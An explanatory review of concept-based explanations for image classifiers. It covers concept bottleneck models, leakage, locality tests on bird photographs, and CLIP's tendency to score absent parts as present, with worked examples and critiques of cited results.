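# How faithfully concept-based explanations describe the image that was classified

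## What a concept-based explanation says about an image

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answer through millions of multiplications and additions. The intermediate numbers mean nothing to a person. A concept-based explanation accounts for the decision in terms people already use, such as a yellow belly, a bone spur or a railway track. Researchers turned to these explanations partly because they were disappointed with heatmaps, an older kind of explanation that marks the pixels that weighed most in a decision. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) objected in *CRAFT* that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not what the network detected there.

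Because a concept-based explanation uses ordinary words, a reader will take it as a description of the image as well as an account of the classifier's decision, but it can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### From pixels to concepts

A photograph enters a network as a grid of colour values. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the numbers in the late layers are called features. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and computes 1,024 features for each square. The features of one square can also carry information from elsewhere in the picture, which makes it harder to say where the evidence for a concept lies.

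To get from features to concepts, this classifier holds a separate list of 1,024 weights for each concept. It multiplies every feature of a square by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The result is the evidence for the concept at that square, and the average over all 256 squares is the concept score:

score = (1/256) × Σ (w · F(p) + b)

Here F(p) is the list of features at square p, w is the concept's list of weights and b is the constant. Training adjusts the weights until the score is high for pictures labeled with the concept and low for the rest.

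A concept bottleneck model bases its final decision only on these scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea and named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One function, g, maps the image x to a score for each concept, and another, f, maps the scores to a class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Their bird classifier used a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and f was a single layer of weights. They trained the two functions independently, sequentially or jointly. Joint training minimises the class error plus a constant times the concept error. The jointly trained model named the wrong species for 19.9% of test photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and it got about 3% of the attributes wrong. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

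That 3% needs a caveat, because the attribute labels in the bird collection were noisy and Koh and colleagues settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", including any with pale wings. The model can therefore learn from a label that is false for the photograph it is attached to. Later variants do without human labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) summarises one kind, in which a language model proposes the concepts and the image-text model CLIP computes the similarity between picture and phrase, which is used in place of a human label.

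Trained scores are one of five ways to get from an image to concepts. A second starts from a trained network and looks for a concept vector, a direction in the space of features that separates, say, pictures of striped things from random pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses such vectors to measure how much a network's "zebra" score rises when its features move slightly towards "striped". This sensitivity does not establish that the animal in a given photograph has stripes. A third way, used by CRAFT, is to search the features for recurring patterns, then show a person the image patches where each pattern is strongest and let them name it. A fourth is a scene graph, which lists the objects in a picture and links them with labelled relations. *RelateAnything* (2026), for instance, numbers the objects and joins pairs of them with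 predicates such as "behind" or "resting on". The fifth is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and writes text, so it can give its reasons in sentences.

### A worked example

A hypothetical bottleneck model has three concepts and two classes, goldfinch and yellow warbler. Given a photograph of a bird, it computes a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Each class has one weight per concept, and a concept contributes its score times that weight to each class.

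| Concept | Score | Goldfinch weight | Contribution | Warbler weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| black wings | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | −1.0 | −0.80 |
| hooked beak | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| **Sum** | | | **2.70** | | **1.35** |

Real models also add a constant to each class's sum, but here the constants are zero. Goldfinch has the higher sum, so the model predicts "goldfinch", and the explanation is the goldfinch half of the table: yellow belly +1.8, black wings +1.2, hooked beak −0.3.

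Anyone who takes this explanation at face value will believe that the photograph shows a bird with a yellow belly, black wings and a beak that is not hooked. They will also believe that these three properties produced the 2.7 and that the yellow belly contributed most of it. They can check the beliefs about the bird by looking at the photograph, but checking the belief about the calculation requires looking into the model.

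Yan and colleagues standardise each concept score by subtracting the concept's average over the training images and dividing by its spread. A score of 0 therefore means "about as much as usual", and a negative score need not mean that the property is absent. Readers who see such a score beside the words "black wings" could read more into it than it supports.

The table also omits where the black is and what the bird is sitting on. It does not show how many birds there are, since a photograph of two birds, one with a yellow belly and the other with black wings, could get the same three scores.

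### Two meanings of "faithful"

An explanation is faithful to the classified image if the image contains what the explanation describes, in the arrangement it describes. It is faithful to the model if it describes what the classifier used to compute its output.

Suppose the photograph really shows a yellow warbler in deep shade. Its wings are olive, but the shade raises the "black wings" score to 0.8. The explanation is now wrong about the bird, but it still describes the calculation correctly, because the model added 0.8 × 1.5 to the goldfinch score and gave the wrong answer as a result.

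Suppose the photograph shows a real goldfinch in a field of dandelions, and the explanation describes its belly, wings and beak correctly. But the 0.9 for "yellow belly" came from the squares that contain dandelions, and it would have been just as high for a bird with a white belly. The explanation is then true of the image but misleading about the model. Yan and colleagues built their system because correct concept scores can rest on neighbouring parts or on the background.

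The literature uses "faithfulness" for both accuracy about the model and accuracy about the image. The first meaning is the usual one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they contrast it with plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) follow them in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. But Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept predictor faithful when it minimizes the expected error between its scores and the true concepts of the images. Their definition does not cover how the class decision was made. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful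 Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, quote the definition about the model and also require accurate concept detection.

Combining two meanings of faithfulness in one score can make a result hard to interpret. In *Relational Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026) had a language model grade explanations from 1 to 5 for "faithfulness", which covered both whether the explanation describes the image accurately and whether the answer depends on what it describes. On a benchmark of questions about images, with one of the vision-language models they tested, their method scored 3.52 and a plain list of concepts scored 2.42. They interpret the gain as a tighter causal link between explanation and answer, but it could equally come from more accurate description, which seems easier for graders to judge.

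A grader who sees only the image and the explanation can check whether the explanation describes the image correctly, but cannot see the computation that produced the classification. Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out human judges for the same reason.

Bottleneck models can have this problem too, even though their explanation is the calculation itself. Kumar and Ahuja argue that merging explanation and model removes the need for a check. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against accepting such claims untested, and a flaw called leakage supports their warning. Leakage means that a concept score carries information beyond its named concept. For example, a model might give yellow-bellied goldfinches 0.9 for "yellow belly" and equally yellow warblers 0.7. The difference has nothing to do with bellies, but the class layer can use it to tell the species apart. Moreau and colleagues measure leakage as the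 information that the predicted score gives about the class, minus the information that the true concept gives, divided by the total uncertainty about the class. Under leakage, the arithmetic in the table is still exact, but the row names don't accurately describe what the scores contain.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even random concepts can be enough to reproduce a network's answers exactly. If the network's features vary in only m independent ways, a class layer can recover them from m or more random mixtures, just as two different mixtures of two unknown numbers can be enough to solve for both. The proof assumes that the features lie in a flat subspace, but random concepts also reached competitive accuracy in experiments. High classification accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

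The two kinds of faithfulness may still be correlated in practice. In a model that Moreau and colleagues trained on illustrated news articles, the concepts it detected worst also leaked most.

### Why explanation and image disagree

When a person finds that an explanation does not match the image, the model, the explanation method or the explanation's format may be at fault, and each problem needs a different fix.

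An explanation may correctly show that the model misread the image. Fel and colleagues describe a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network classified as "shovel". Their method traced the decision to two concepts, "dirt", which is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and "ski pants", which people typically wear to shovel snow from a driveway. The astronaut is not wearing ski pants, but changing the explanation to "astronaut's trousers" would hide the model's error. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore oppose using human-provided correct answers in tests of faithfulness to the model, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones.

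This error has to be fixed in the model. In a bottleneck model, a person can correct the concept score by hand, one picture at a time. If someone sets "black wings" to 0 for the shaded warbler, the goldfinch sum falls from 2.7 to 1.5, the warbler sum rises from 1.35 to 2.15, and the model correctly answers "warbler". Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy substantially. They also provide a counterfactual explanation, which is that the model would have answered "warbler" if it had not scored the wings as black. But as Yan and colleagues point out, these corrections don't change the concept predictor, so it will make the same mistake on the next shaded bird. They instead train with outlines of the region where each concept appears, so that the concept's score comes to depend on that region.

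An explanation method can also describe a sound model incorrectly. This is mainly a risk for methods that explain a finished network from outside. If an ordinary network gives "goldfinch" a score of 2.7 and the method lists concepts whose contributions add up to 1.1, more than half of the score is unexplained, however well those concepts fit the bird. Kumar and Ahuja test explanations in roughly this way, by combining concept strengths and importances in a simple sum and comparing the result with the network's output for every class. Some earlier tests rebuilt the features from the concepts and fed them back into the original network. Those tests didn't use the stated importances, so they couldn't detect wrong ones. Under the stricter test, many visually compelling methods were not faithful to the model.

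In this case the explanation method needs to change, so retraining the classifier would be pointless. *FACE* (2025) uses the network's own predictions to guide the search for concepts, so that the concepts reflect what the network computes. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) go further and build a new network in which a concept's contribution to the class score can be traced from any layer. The resulting explanation is better founded, but it describes the new network rather than the classifier people may already be using.

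Finally, an explanation can mislead the reader even when every item in it is true, because its format can't show what the classification depended on. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, describes a classifier that judges a scene dangerous because children are playing soccer next to railway tracks. If the explanation consists of snippets from other pictures that show children playing soccer in all sorts of places, it matches the children and the game but leaves out how close they are to the tracks, which is what made the scene dangerous.

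Concept scores, however accurate, do not show how the objects in an image relate to each other. That requires a different format, such as the triplets of subject, predicate and object that Yamaguchi and Nishida use, as in a cat that "stands on" a moss-covered branch. Even triplets cannot express some relations. The labelling instructions in *RelateAnything* forbid the word "between" because it needs two reference objects and a triplet has room for only one.

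It also matters whether the relation was available to the classifier. An ordinary network may have used it, in which case a list of objects leaves out part of the reason for the classification. In a bottleneck like the one in the table, each score is a single number for the whole picture, with no separate entry for which bird has the black wings. Adding "on the same bird" to the explanation would describe the photograph more accurately, but it could wrongly imply that the model computed this relation. In that case, both the bottleneck and the explanation need a way to represent relations.

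### Which kinds of concept the methods cover

Relations between concepts were a known gap when Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. The methods they reviewed covered objects, such as a person, parts of objects, such as a beak, and attributes, such as the colour, material and texture of a thing, the contrast of an image, or whether a scene is sunny. Nearly all of these concepts were static, and the little work on video looked for objects rather than patterns of movement. Lee and colleagues called for concepts that extend over time and for representations that capture how concepts relate.

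Actions have since received more attention. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a bottleneck model for video with concepts for motion as well as for objects and scenes. They extracted sequences of body poses from short clips and grouped similar ones. Each group became a concept, which a viewer sees as a moving figure without clothes or background. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) mentions another video model whose designers compared object-only concept sets with action-only ones. Pose sequences need several frames, so they don't help with a single photograph. For still pictures, the triplets of Yamaguchi and Nishida are one recent way to represent relations. A vision-language model writes new triplets for each question and estimates how important each one is, without a separately trained score for each relation.

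## Bird photographs: attributes predicted from the wrong part of the bird

The goldfinch whose "yellow belly" score came from dandelions was invented, but real bird classifiers have a similar fault, except that the misplaced evidence tends to come from another part of the same bird. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew heatmaps for single concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. Heatmaps are not fully reliable, so later researchers changed the photograph and measured how the score changed. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) erased a bird's head, and a standard bottleneck model's score for "gray forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

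A single example of an erased head is only anecdotal evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into three tests and applies them to several kinds of bottleneck model.

### The local region and the three tests

The local region of a concept is the smallest set of pixels that is enough to tell whether the concept is present in a given image. For "white tail" it is the tail. Raman and colleagues write L_j(x) for the local region of concept j in image x. A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside this region do not change the concept's score. If a concept depends on the entire scene, its local region is the whole image, so the tests cannot detect a violation. In the formulas below, g(x)_j is the score of concept j, between 0 and 1, and k is the number of concepts.

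The adversarial test keeps the local region fixed and lets a search algorithm alter all the other pixels, so as to move the score as far as possible:

(1/k) × Σ_j max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, where x′ equals x inside L_j(x)

A result of 0.4 means that the search could shift a score by 0.4 on average without changing the pixels that matter. Raman and colleagues call this quantity "locality leakage", which is different from the leakage described earlier.

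Images altered in this way may look like nothing a camera would produce. The swap test therefore uses only images from the dataset. It replaces x with the image x′ whose score for concept j differs most, among those with the same label c_j for that concept:

(1/k) × Σ_j max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, where x′ is in the dataset and c′_j = c_j

Two photographs of white-tailed birds should both get a high "white tail" score, whatever else they show. But the formula doesn't include any image region, so it is weak evidence about which part of the bird the predictor used. A predictor that inferred the tail's colour from the chest would pass perfectly on any dataset where the two colours always match.

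The masking test blacks out part of the picture. If M(x, j) is the image with the local region of concept j covered, the effect of masking the relevant part is

(1/k) × Σ_j |g(M(x, j))_j − g(x)_j|

The effect of masking an unrelated part is computed the same way, but with M(x, i) in place of M(x, j), averaged over every concept i whose region does not overlap with that of j. If a predictor relies on the right part, the effect should be high for relevant masks and low for unrelated ones.

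### Results on shapes, birds and everyday scenes

Raman and colleagues began with artificial pictures that have one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent of each other, so a network gains nothing by using one position to predict another. They then turned to CUB, the bird photographs with 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues had used, and to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, from which they took ten kinds of object as concepts. CUB marks the centre of each body part, and the masks covered everything within 0.3 image widths of that centre, except pixels closer to the centre of another part. For COCO, the masks were the dataset's boxes around objects.

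On the artificial shapes, networks of three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, but the adversarial result was never below 0.4, and with seven layers it was above 0.9 on every version of the dataset. Depth affected this result more than the number of weights did. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images all failed to solve the problem without reducing accuracy.

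The swap test results were more encouraging. A network's scores varied less between images with the same label when it had been trained on more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, this variation fell to 0.06 for eight shapes and 0.14 for birds and everyday scenes.

Raman and colleagues used the masking test to compare the standard bottleneck with three variants. The label-free bottleneck uses concepts that come from a language model. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. The probabilistic bottleneck represents each concept by a probability distribution, to express uncertainty.

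| Images | Model | Relevant part masked | Unrelated part masked | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | standard | 0.500 | 0.052 | 1.000 |
| Shapes | concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.724 |
| Shapes | probabilistic | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.635 |
| CUB | standard | 0.113 | 0.107 | – |
| CUB | label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 | – |
| CUB | concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 | – |
| CUB | probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 | – |
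| COCO | standard | 0.144 | 0.095 | – |
| COCO | concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 | – |
| COCO | probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 | – |

For all four models, covering the part of the bird that a concept names had almost the same effect as covering some other part. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave the same pattern, so the black colour probably didn't cause it.

The size of the numbers is harder to interpret. Raman and colleagues describe the values of up to 0.15 as a loss of accuracy, but the formula measures the average movement of a score. It also averages over attributes that the bird does not have. The 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as the possible colours of a wing, and a bird usually has only one or a few of the values in each group. Most scores are therefore near 0 before any masking and have little room to fall. Even a predictor that lost all its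 evidence under the mask might show an average movement of only about 0.25. The evidence against the bird models is that the two masking columns are so close.

On the artificial shapes, the standard model has the worst possible adversarial result, 1.000, but by far the best separation between relevant and unrelated masks. Its 0.500 on the masking test is what one would expect from a predictor that depends entirely on the right position. When a mask hides a square, the "square" score falls from 1 to 0 and the "triangle" score stays at 0, so the average drop is one half. The two results can both be true because the tests measure different things. The adversarial test searches all possible pixel values for the worst case, and neural networks are notoriously easy to fool in this way. A bad result on that test does not show that the network uses the outside pixels on an ordinary picture.

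Raman and colleagues recommend the concept embedding and probabilistic models, partly because of their lower adversarial results. The masking columns point the other way, since on the shapes both variants reacted almost as much to an unrelated mask as to a relevant one. (The caption of their table says that they left masking out for these images, although the table prints values, so this comparison needs some caution.)

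On the birds, the probabilistic model's 0.008 and 0.007 could mean either that its scores are robust or that they hardly respond to any mask. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, interpret the low values as insensitivity, and they ran their own test on a concept embedding model. Blurring the part that a concept names lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on average, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have seen a new classification with nearly the same explanation.

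On COCO, the probabilistic model reacted three times as strongly to relevant masks as to unrelated ones. This ratio is higher than the standard model's, but the difference is smaller, at 0.016 against 0.049. Raman and colleagues count the probabilistic model's gap as the wider one, which is right only for the ratio.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on label-free models in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. When they blanked out the box around a bird part, two label-free models kept 87% and 90% of their scores for the concepts located there. A model they had trained to tie concepts to regions did only modestly better, keeping 79%. These percentages make the models look worse than they are, because Jeon and colleagues first passed the scores through a function that turns a neutral 0 into 0.5, so a score that lost all its evidence would still keep a good part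 of its value.

### Why a covered tail still has a colour

In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, a black disc hides a bird's tail and the model's prediction of the tail's colour does not change. They repeated this with discs of up to 0.3 image widths, using only predictions that were at least 75% confident before the tail was hidden. Even the large discs did not change the predictions much, although they should have moved towards 50% if they depended on the hidden area. The model probably predicts the tail's colour from the chest or the head.

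Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about how well this can work. Suppose a predictor knows some concepts perfectly and has to state another, "white tail", from those alone. It has a list of s clues, such as "the chest is white". Each clue applies to at least a fraction β of the images, and where it applies, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. The predictor answers according to the first clue on the list that applies, and says "no" if none does. According to the theorem,

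error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The α term covers images where a clue applied and misled, and (1 − β)^s covers images where no clue applied. With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.08. Five clues, each available for only half of the birds, would therefore be enough to predict the tail attribute correctly about 92% of the time without using any of the tail's pixels.

However, the proof multiplies the chances that the clues fail to apply, which treats the clues as independent, and the theorem doesn't state that assumption. If the five clues always apply together, half of the images have no clue at all. If half of the birds in those images have white tails, no rule based on the clues can get the error below 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275, more than three times the stated bound. The proof also assumes that a clue is still 95% reliable on the images where all earlier clues failed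 to apply. Without that assumption, five independent clues that each apply to half of the images only guarantee an error of at most about 0.16 (5 × 0.5 × 0.05, plus 0.03).

The idea behind the theorem holds without any assumption about independence. If chest and tail were both white or both not white in 95% of birds, a predictor that used the chest's color to predict the tail's would be right 95% of the time. This shows only that a good predictor of this kind exists, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one.

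Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, had already done such experiments. They generated scenes with rings, faceted balls and four other shapes, and made the ring and the faceted ball appear together more and more often. Then they tested the networks on scenes where the two were unrelated. Accuracy stayed high for the ring but fell sharply for the faceted ball once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. When the two shapes had always appeared together in training, the network recognised the ring with 99.5% accuracy and the ball with 43.1%. It had apparently learned the easier shape and used it to predict the other. An ordinary test set, with the same correlations as the training data, did not reveal the problem.

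The labels in CUB are correlated in the same way. Heidemann and colleagues found that a yellow belly, a yellow breast and yellow underparts nearly always go together. They also found that, for strongly correlated pairs of attributes, the model did worse on photographs where only one was labelled present than on photographs where both or neither were, as one would expect if it were using one attribute to predict the other. Giving such images more weight during training improved accuracy in the artificial scenes, for example from 71.9% to 80.6% for the faceted ball at a correlation of 0.94.

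Some of the correlation between attributes in CUB is natural, and the labelling adds more. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, even photographs where a branch hides the tail. Training therefore penalises a predictor for giving a low "white tail" score to a bird of a white-tailed species whose tail is out of sight. Saralajew and colleagues compared the majority labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, or 84% when the comparison is restricted to annotations made with full certainty. A model that described each photograph exactly as its annotator did would therefore get about 18% of the majority labels "wrong". The bottleneck models that Saralajew and colleagues trained got only about 5% wrong, which they attribute to cues about the species. This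 makes Koh and colleagues' error of about 3% look less reassuring.

To identify these cues, Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which every concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. With majority labels, the patch was near the part named by the concept for 80% of the head concepts, 18% of the body concepts and 1% of the tail concepts. The model mostly used the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species, to predict the attributes of the rest of the bird. When they trained the same model on the annotations of each photograph, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%. Restricting a model to small patches makes its evidence traceable but doesn't ensure that the evidence comes from the right place.

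Better labels reduce accuracy, because the attributes do not contain enough information to identify the species. Classifiers that received the annotators' own answers for a photograph identified the right species only 37.5% of the time. This figure is not an upper limit, because the annotations are noisy, with only one annotator per photograph, and an image can show finer differences than a yes or no records. But much of the 70% or 80% accuracy that bottleneck models reach on CUB probably comes from information that the named attributes don't express.

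Bottleneck models can sometimes use the right region. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained ordinary bottleneck models on pictures of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. When the combinations varied, between 70% and 80% of the positive evidence for most cards lay on the correct card. When they used fixed hands, so that the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, the model no longer distinguished most of the cards from one another. This evidence comes from heatmaps, but Raman and colleagues' results with masks are consistent with it. The standard model's gap between relevant and unrelated masks is wide for independent shapes, smaller for everyday objects and almost nil for birds. Furby and colleagues' results for chest x-rays were less clear. Even with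 separate labels for each image, less than 40% of the positive evidence fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined.

### Locality is not the same as leakage

Failures of locality are easy to confuse with leakage, where a score carries information beyond its named concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines both without reference to pixels. Its definition of leakage about the class is close to what Moreau and colleagues measure: the model's version of a concept reveals more about the class than the true concept does. Leakage about other concepts is defined the same way, with another concept in place of the class.

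Each fault can therefore occur without the other. A predictor that infers the tail's colour from the chest uses the wrong part of the bird, but it has no leakage if its output is exactly 1 or 0 and matches the label, because its score then contains only what the label contains. Another predictor might use only the tail, and so respect locality, but leak the species because its score also reflects slight differences in the feathers.

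Raman and colleagues found that leakage and locality did not vary together. Two existing measures of impurity in concept scores stayed low at every network depth, while the adversarial result varied widely. Extra connections that bypass the concepts, which can reduce leakage, did not improve locality. Majority labels add another problem, because they contain information about the species that the photograph may not show. A score that matches such a label perfectly counts as free of leakage, even if it includes information that is not visible in the photograph.

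Espinosa Zarlenga, one of Raman's co-authors, argues that some leakage is useful because a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs other information to classify well. With only 22 bird attributes, a model that also had 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and its concept scores were about as accurate. It also classified more accurately when someone supplied the correct concepts by hand. This is a good argument for giving a model extra information beside the named scores, but it does little to justify a "white tail" score that comes from the bird's head, because the named score itself is then based on the wrong evidence.

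### People also infer what they cannot see

The best defence of these models is that people also infer the attributes of parts they can't see. A birdwatcher who recognises a crow by its head will say its tail is black even if a branch hides it, and will nearly always be right. Raman and colleagues themselves point out that the colour of a hidden tail can only be predicted from something else, such as the chest.

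This defence upholds the accuracy of the score, since the bird often does have the attribute. It also weakens the masking test. If the score stays steady when the tail is covered, the model may have been using both the head and the tail, and the head alone was enough. Ruling this out requires images in which the head and tail give conflicting evidence, such as a photograph with the tail repainted. Heidemann and colleagues' comparison comes close, since it singles out birds that have only one of two linked attributes, and the models did worse on those birds. Saralajew and colleagues' patches are more direct evidence. They counted only photographs in which the part was visible, and the model still relied on the head.

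The explanation is harder to defend than the score. A reader who sees "black tail" among the reasons will assume that the photograph shows a black tail. When the tail is hidden, the statement may be true of the bird, but the image does not support it. Image-text models can even give high scores to things that are absent altogether. The list of reasons also looks stronger than it is if the belly, wing and tail scores all come from the head, because the three reasons then rest on one piece of evidence. And if the model in effect recognises the species first and predicts the tail colour to match, then "a crow, because its tail is black" has the order backwards. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this, since classifiers can be accurate even with meaningless concepts.

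Inferring attributes from typical birds also fails on unusual ones, such as the crow with pale wings, where a person would most want to know what the model had detected. Correcting scores by hand may also work less well. Saralajew and colleagues argue that if the "black tail" score tracks the species, the class layer learns to use it as evidence of species, so a user who inspects the tail and changes the score supplies a value with a different meaning. They did not test this directly.

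A birdwatcher can say "I can't see the tail, but crows have black ones". CUB's annotators could make a similar distinction because they recorded whether each attribute was visible. The usual 112 majority labels omit visibility, so a bottleneck model trained on them cannot mark a tail attribute as inferred.

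## Concepts scored as present when they are absent: image-text models

The bird classifiers trained on CUB had human-made concept labels, even if the majority vote distorted them. Most newer concept-based classifiers have no such labels because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, labelling every concept in every picture takes a lot of work and money. Developers usually use similarity scores from the image-text model CLIP instead. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 concept-based models. All but one use CLIP, two of them together with a language model.

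When CLIP wrongly reports a concept as present or absent because of the context, Kazmierczak and colleagues call it concept hallucination.

### How CLIP scores a phrase

CLIP contains two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the two lists have the same length. CLIP's training used pictures with captions. It moved the embedding of each picture closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

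S = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u is the image's embedding, v is the text's embedding, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the embeddings' lengths. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if u = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the score is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6.

Developers can therefore add a concept just by typing a phrase. Some train a separate concept predictor to imitate the scores, while others pass the scores straight to the class layer. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) does the latter and rescales each concept's scores so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A rescaled score of 0.9 for "long tail" means that the photograph's similarity to the phrase is near the top of the training range, not that a long tail is 90% likely to be visible.

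Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared CLIP's concept labels with human ones. They measured precision, the share of reported concepts that the human labels confirm, and recall, the share of human-labelled concepts that CLIP finds. Precision and recall were 0.53 and 0.58 on CUB, 0.58 and 0.65 on photographs of celebrities, and 0.32 and 0.30 on computer-drawn shapes. A model can predict classes accurately despite such errors. On the celebrity photographs, a bottleneck model using CLIP scores directly predicted the gender label slightly better than one trained on human concept labels, although its concept scores agreed with those labels much less closely.

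*RA-ClipScore* (2026) suggests two causes. CLIP condenses the whole picture into a single embedding, which limits what it can express about one region or about relations (discussed in a later section). Its training also makes texts compete for each picture, which strengthens the dominant attribute and weakens others that are present. If a photograph's dominant attribute is that it shows an oriole, phrases associated with orioles may score well whatever the bird's pose.

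### The same class with and without the part

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this by comparing pictures of one class that differ in whether a concept is visible. In one scenario, they scored the phrase "long tail" against photographs of orchard orioles with visible tails, orchard orioles with hidden tails, and, for comparison, least auklets, which are small seabirds without a long tail. The orioles with hidden tails should score about as low as the auklets if the score depends on what is visible, and about as high as the other orioles if it depends on the species.

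Kazmierczak and colleagues used ten such scenarios for CUB, ten for ImageNet (a large collection of pictures of everyday things) and nine for MonumAI (908 pictures of monuments in four architectural styles). One ImageNet scenario pairs tiger cats and "tail" with gondolas, and one MonumAI scenario pairs Gothic buildings and "pointed arch" with Hispanic-Muslim ones. For ImageNet, they used a companion dataset of outlined parts to identify which pictures contain the concept. CUB has no such outlines for these phrases, so they used Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. They selected pictures at random and repeated the process ten times.

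| Dataset | Right class, concept visible | Right class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The scores are presumably cosines multiplied by 100, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group without the concept scored higher than the group with it.

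On CUB, the average score rose by 2.88 when the picture showed the right species, but changed by only −0.03 when the part was visible. The corresponding changes were 1.38 and 0.07 on MonumAI, and 4.36 and 0.17 on ImageNet. The score therefore depends far more on the class than on whether the part is visible. Tossing a coin would give a failure rate of 0.50. Even 0.40 is poor for a comparison of groups, because averaging over many pictures should reveal a small but reliable difference.

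The evidence for hallucination comes mainly from the two groups of the same class, because the gap to the other class is less informative. A gondola differs from a tiger cat in nearly everything, so gondolas could score lower for "tail" simply because no animal is present. One of the bird scenarios also seems badly chosen, since its concept is "brown or grayish body" and its comparison species, the rock wren, is itself greyish-brown.

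That comparison is also imperfect. If Grounding DINO missed a tail, the photograph went into the wrong group, which would make the two CUB averages more alike. Such errors can't fully explain CLIP's poor results, because CLIP also did badly on ImageNet, where the part outlines didn't come from a detector.

Kazmierczak and colleagues point out a more serious confound. The pictures without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to get higher scores. If a visible tail and a close-up each added 0.5 to the score, close-ups of orioles with no visible tail would score the same as wider shots with the tail in view, even though CLIP responds to tails. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that CLIP doesn't respond to the part, but it does show that a user can't tell from the score alone whether the part is in the picture, because the user can't know how much of the score came from the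 framing.

Painting the tail out of a photograph and scoring the edited image again would separate the two effects. Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test by blanking out bird parts, but they tested concept predictors trained with the help of image-text models, not CLIP's own scores.

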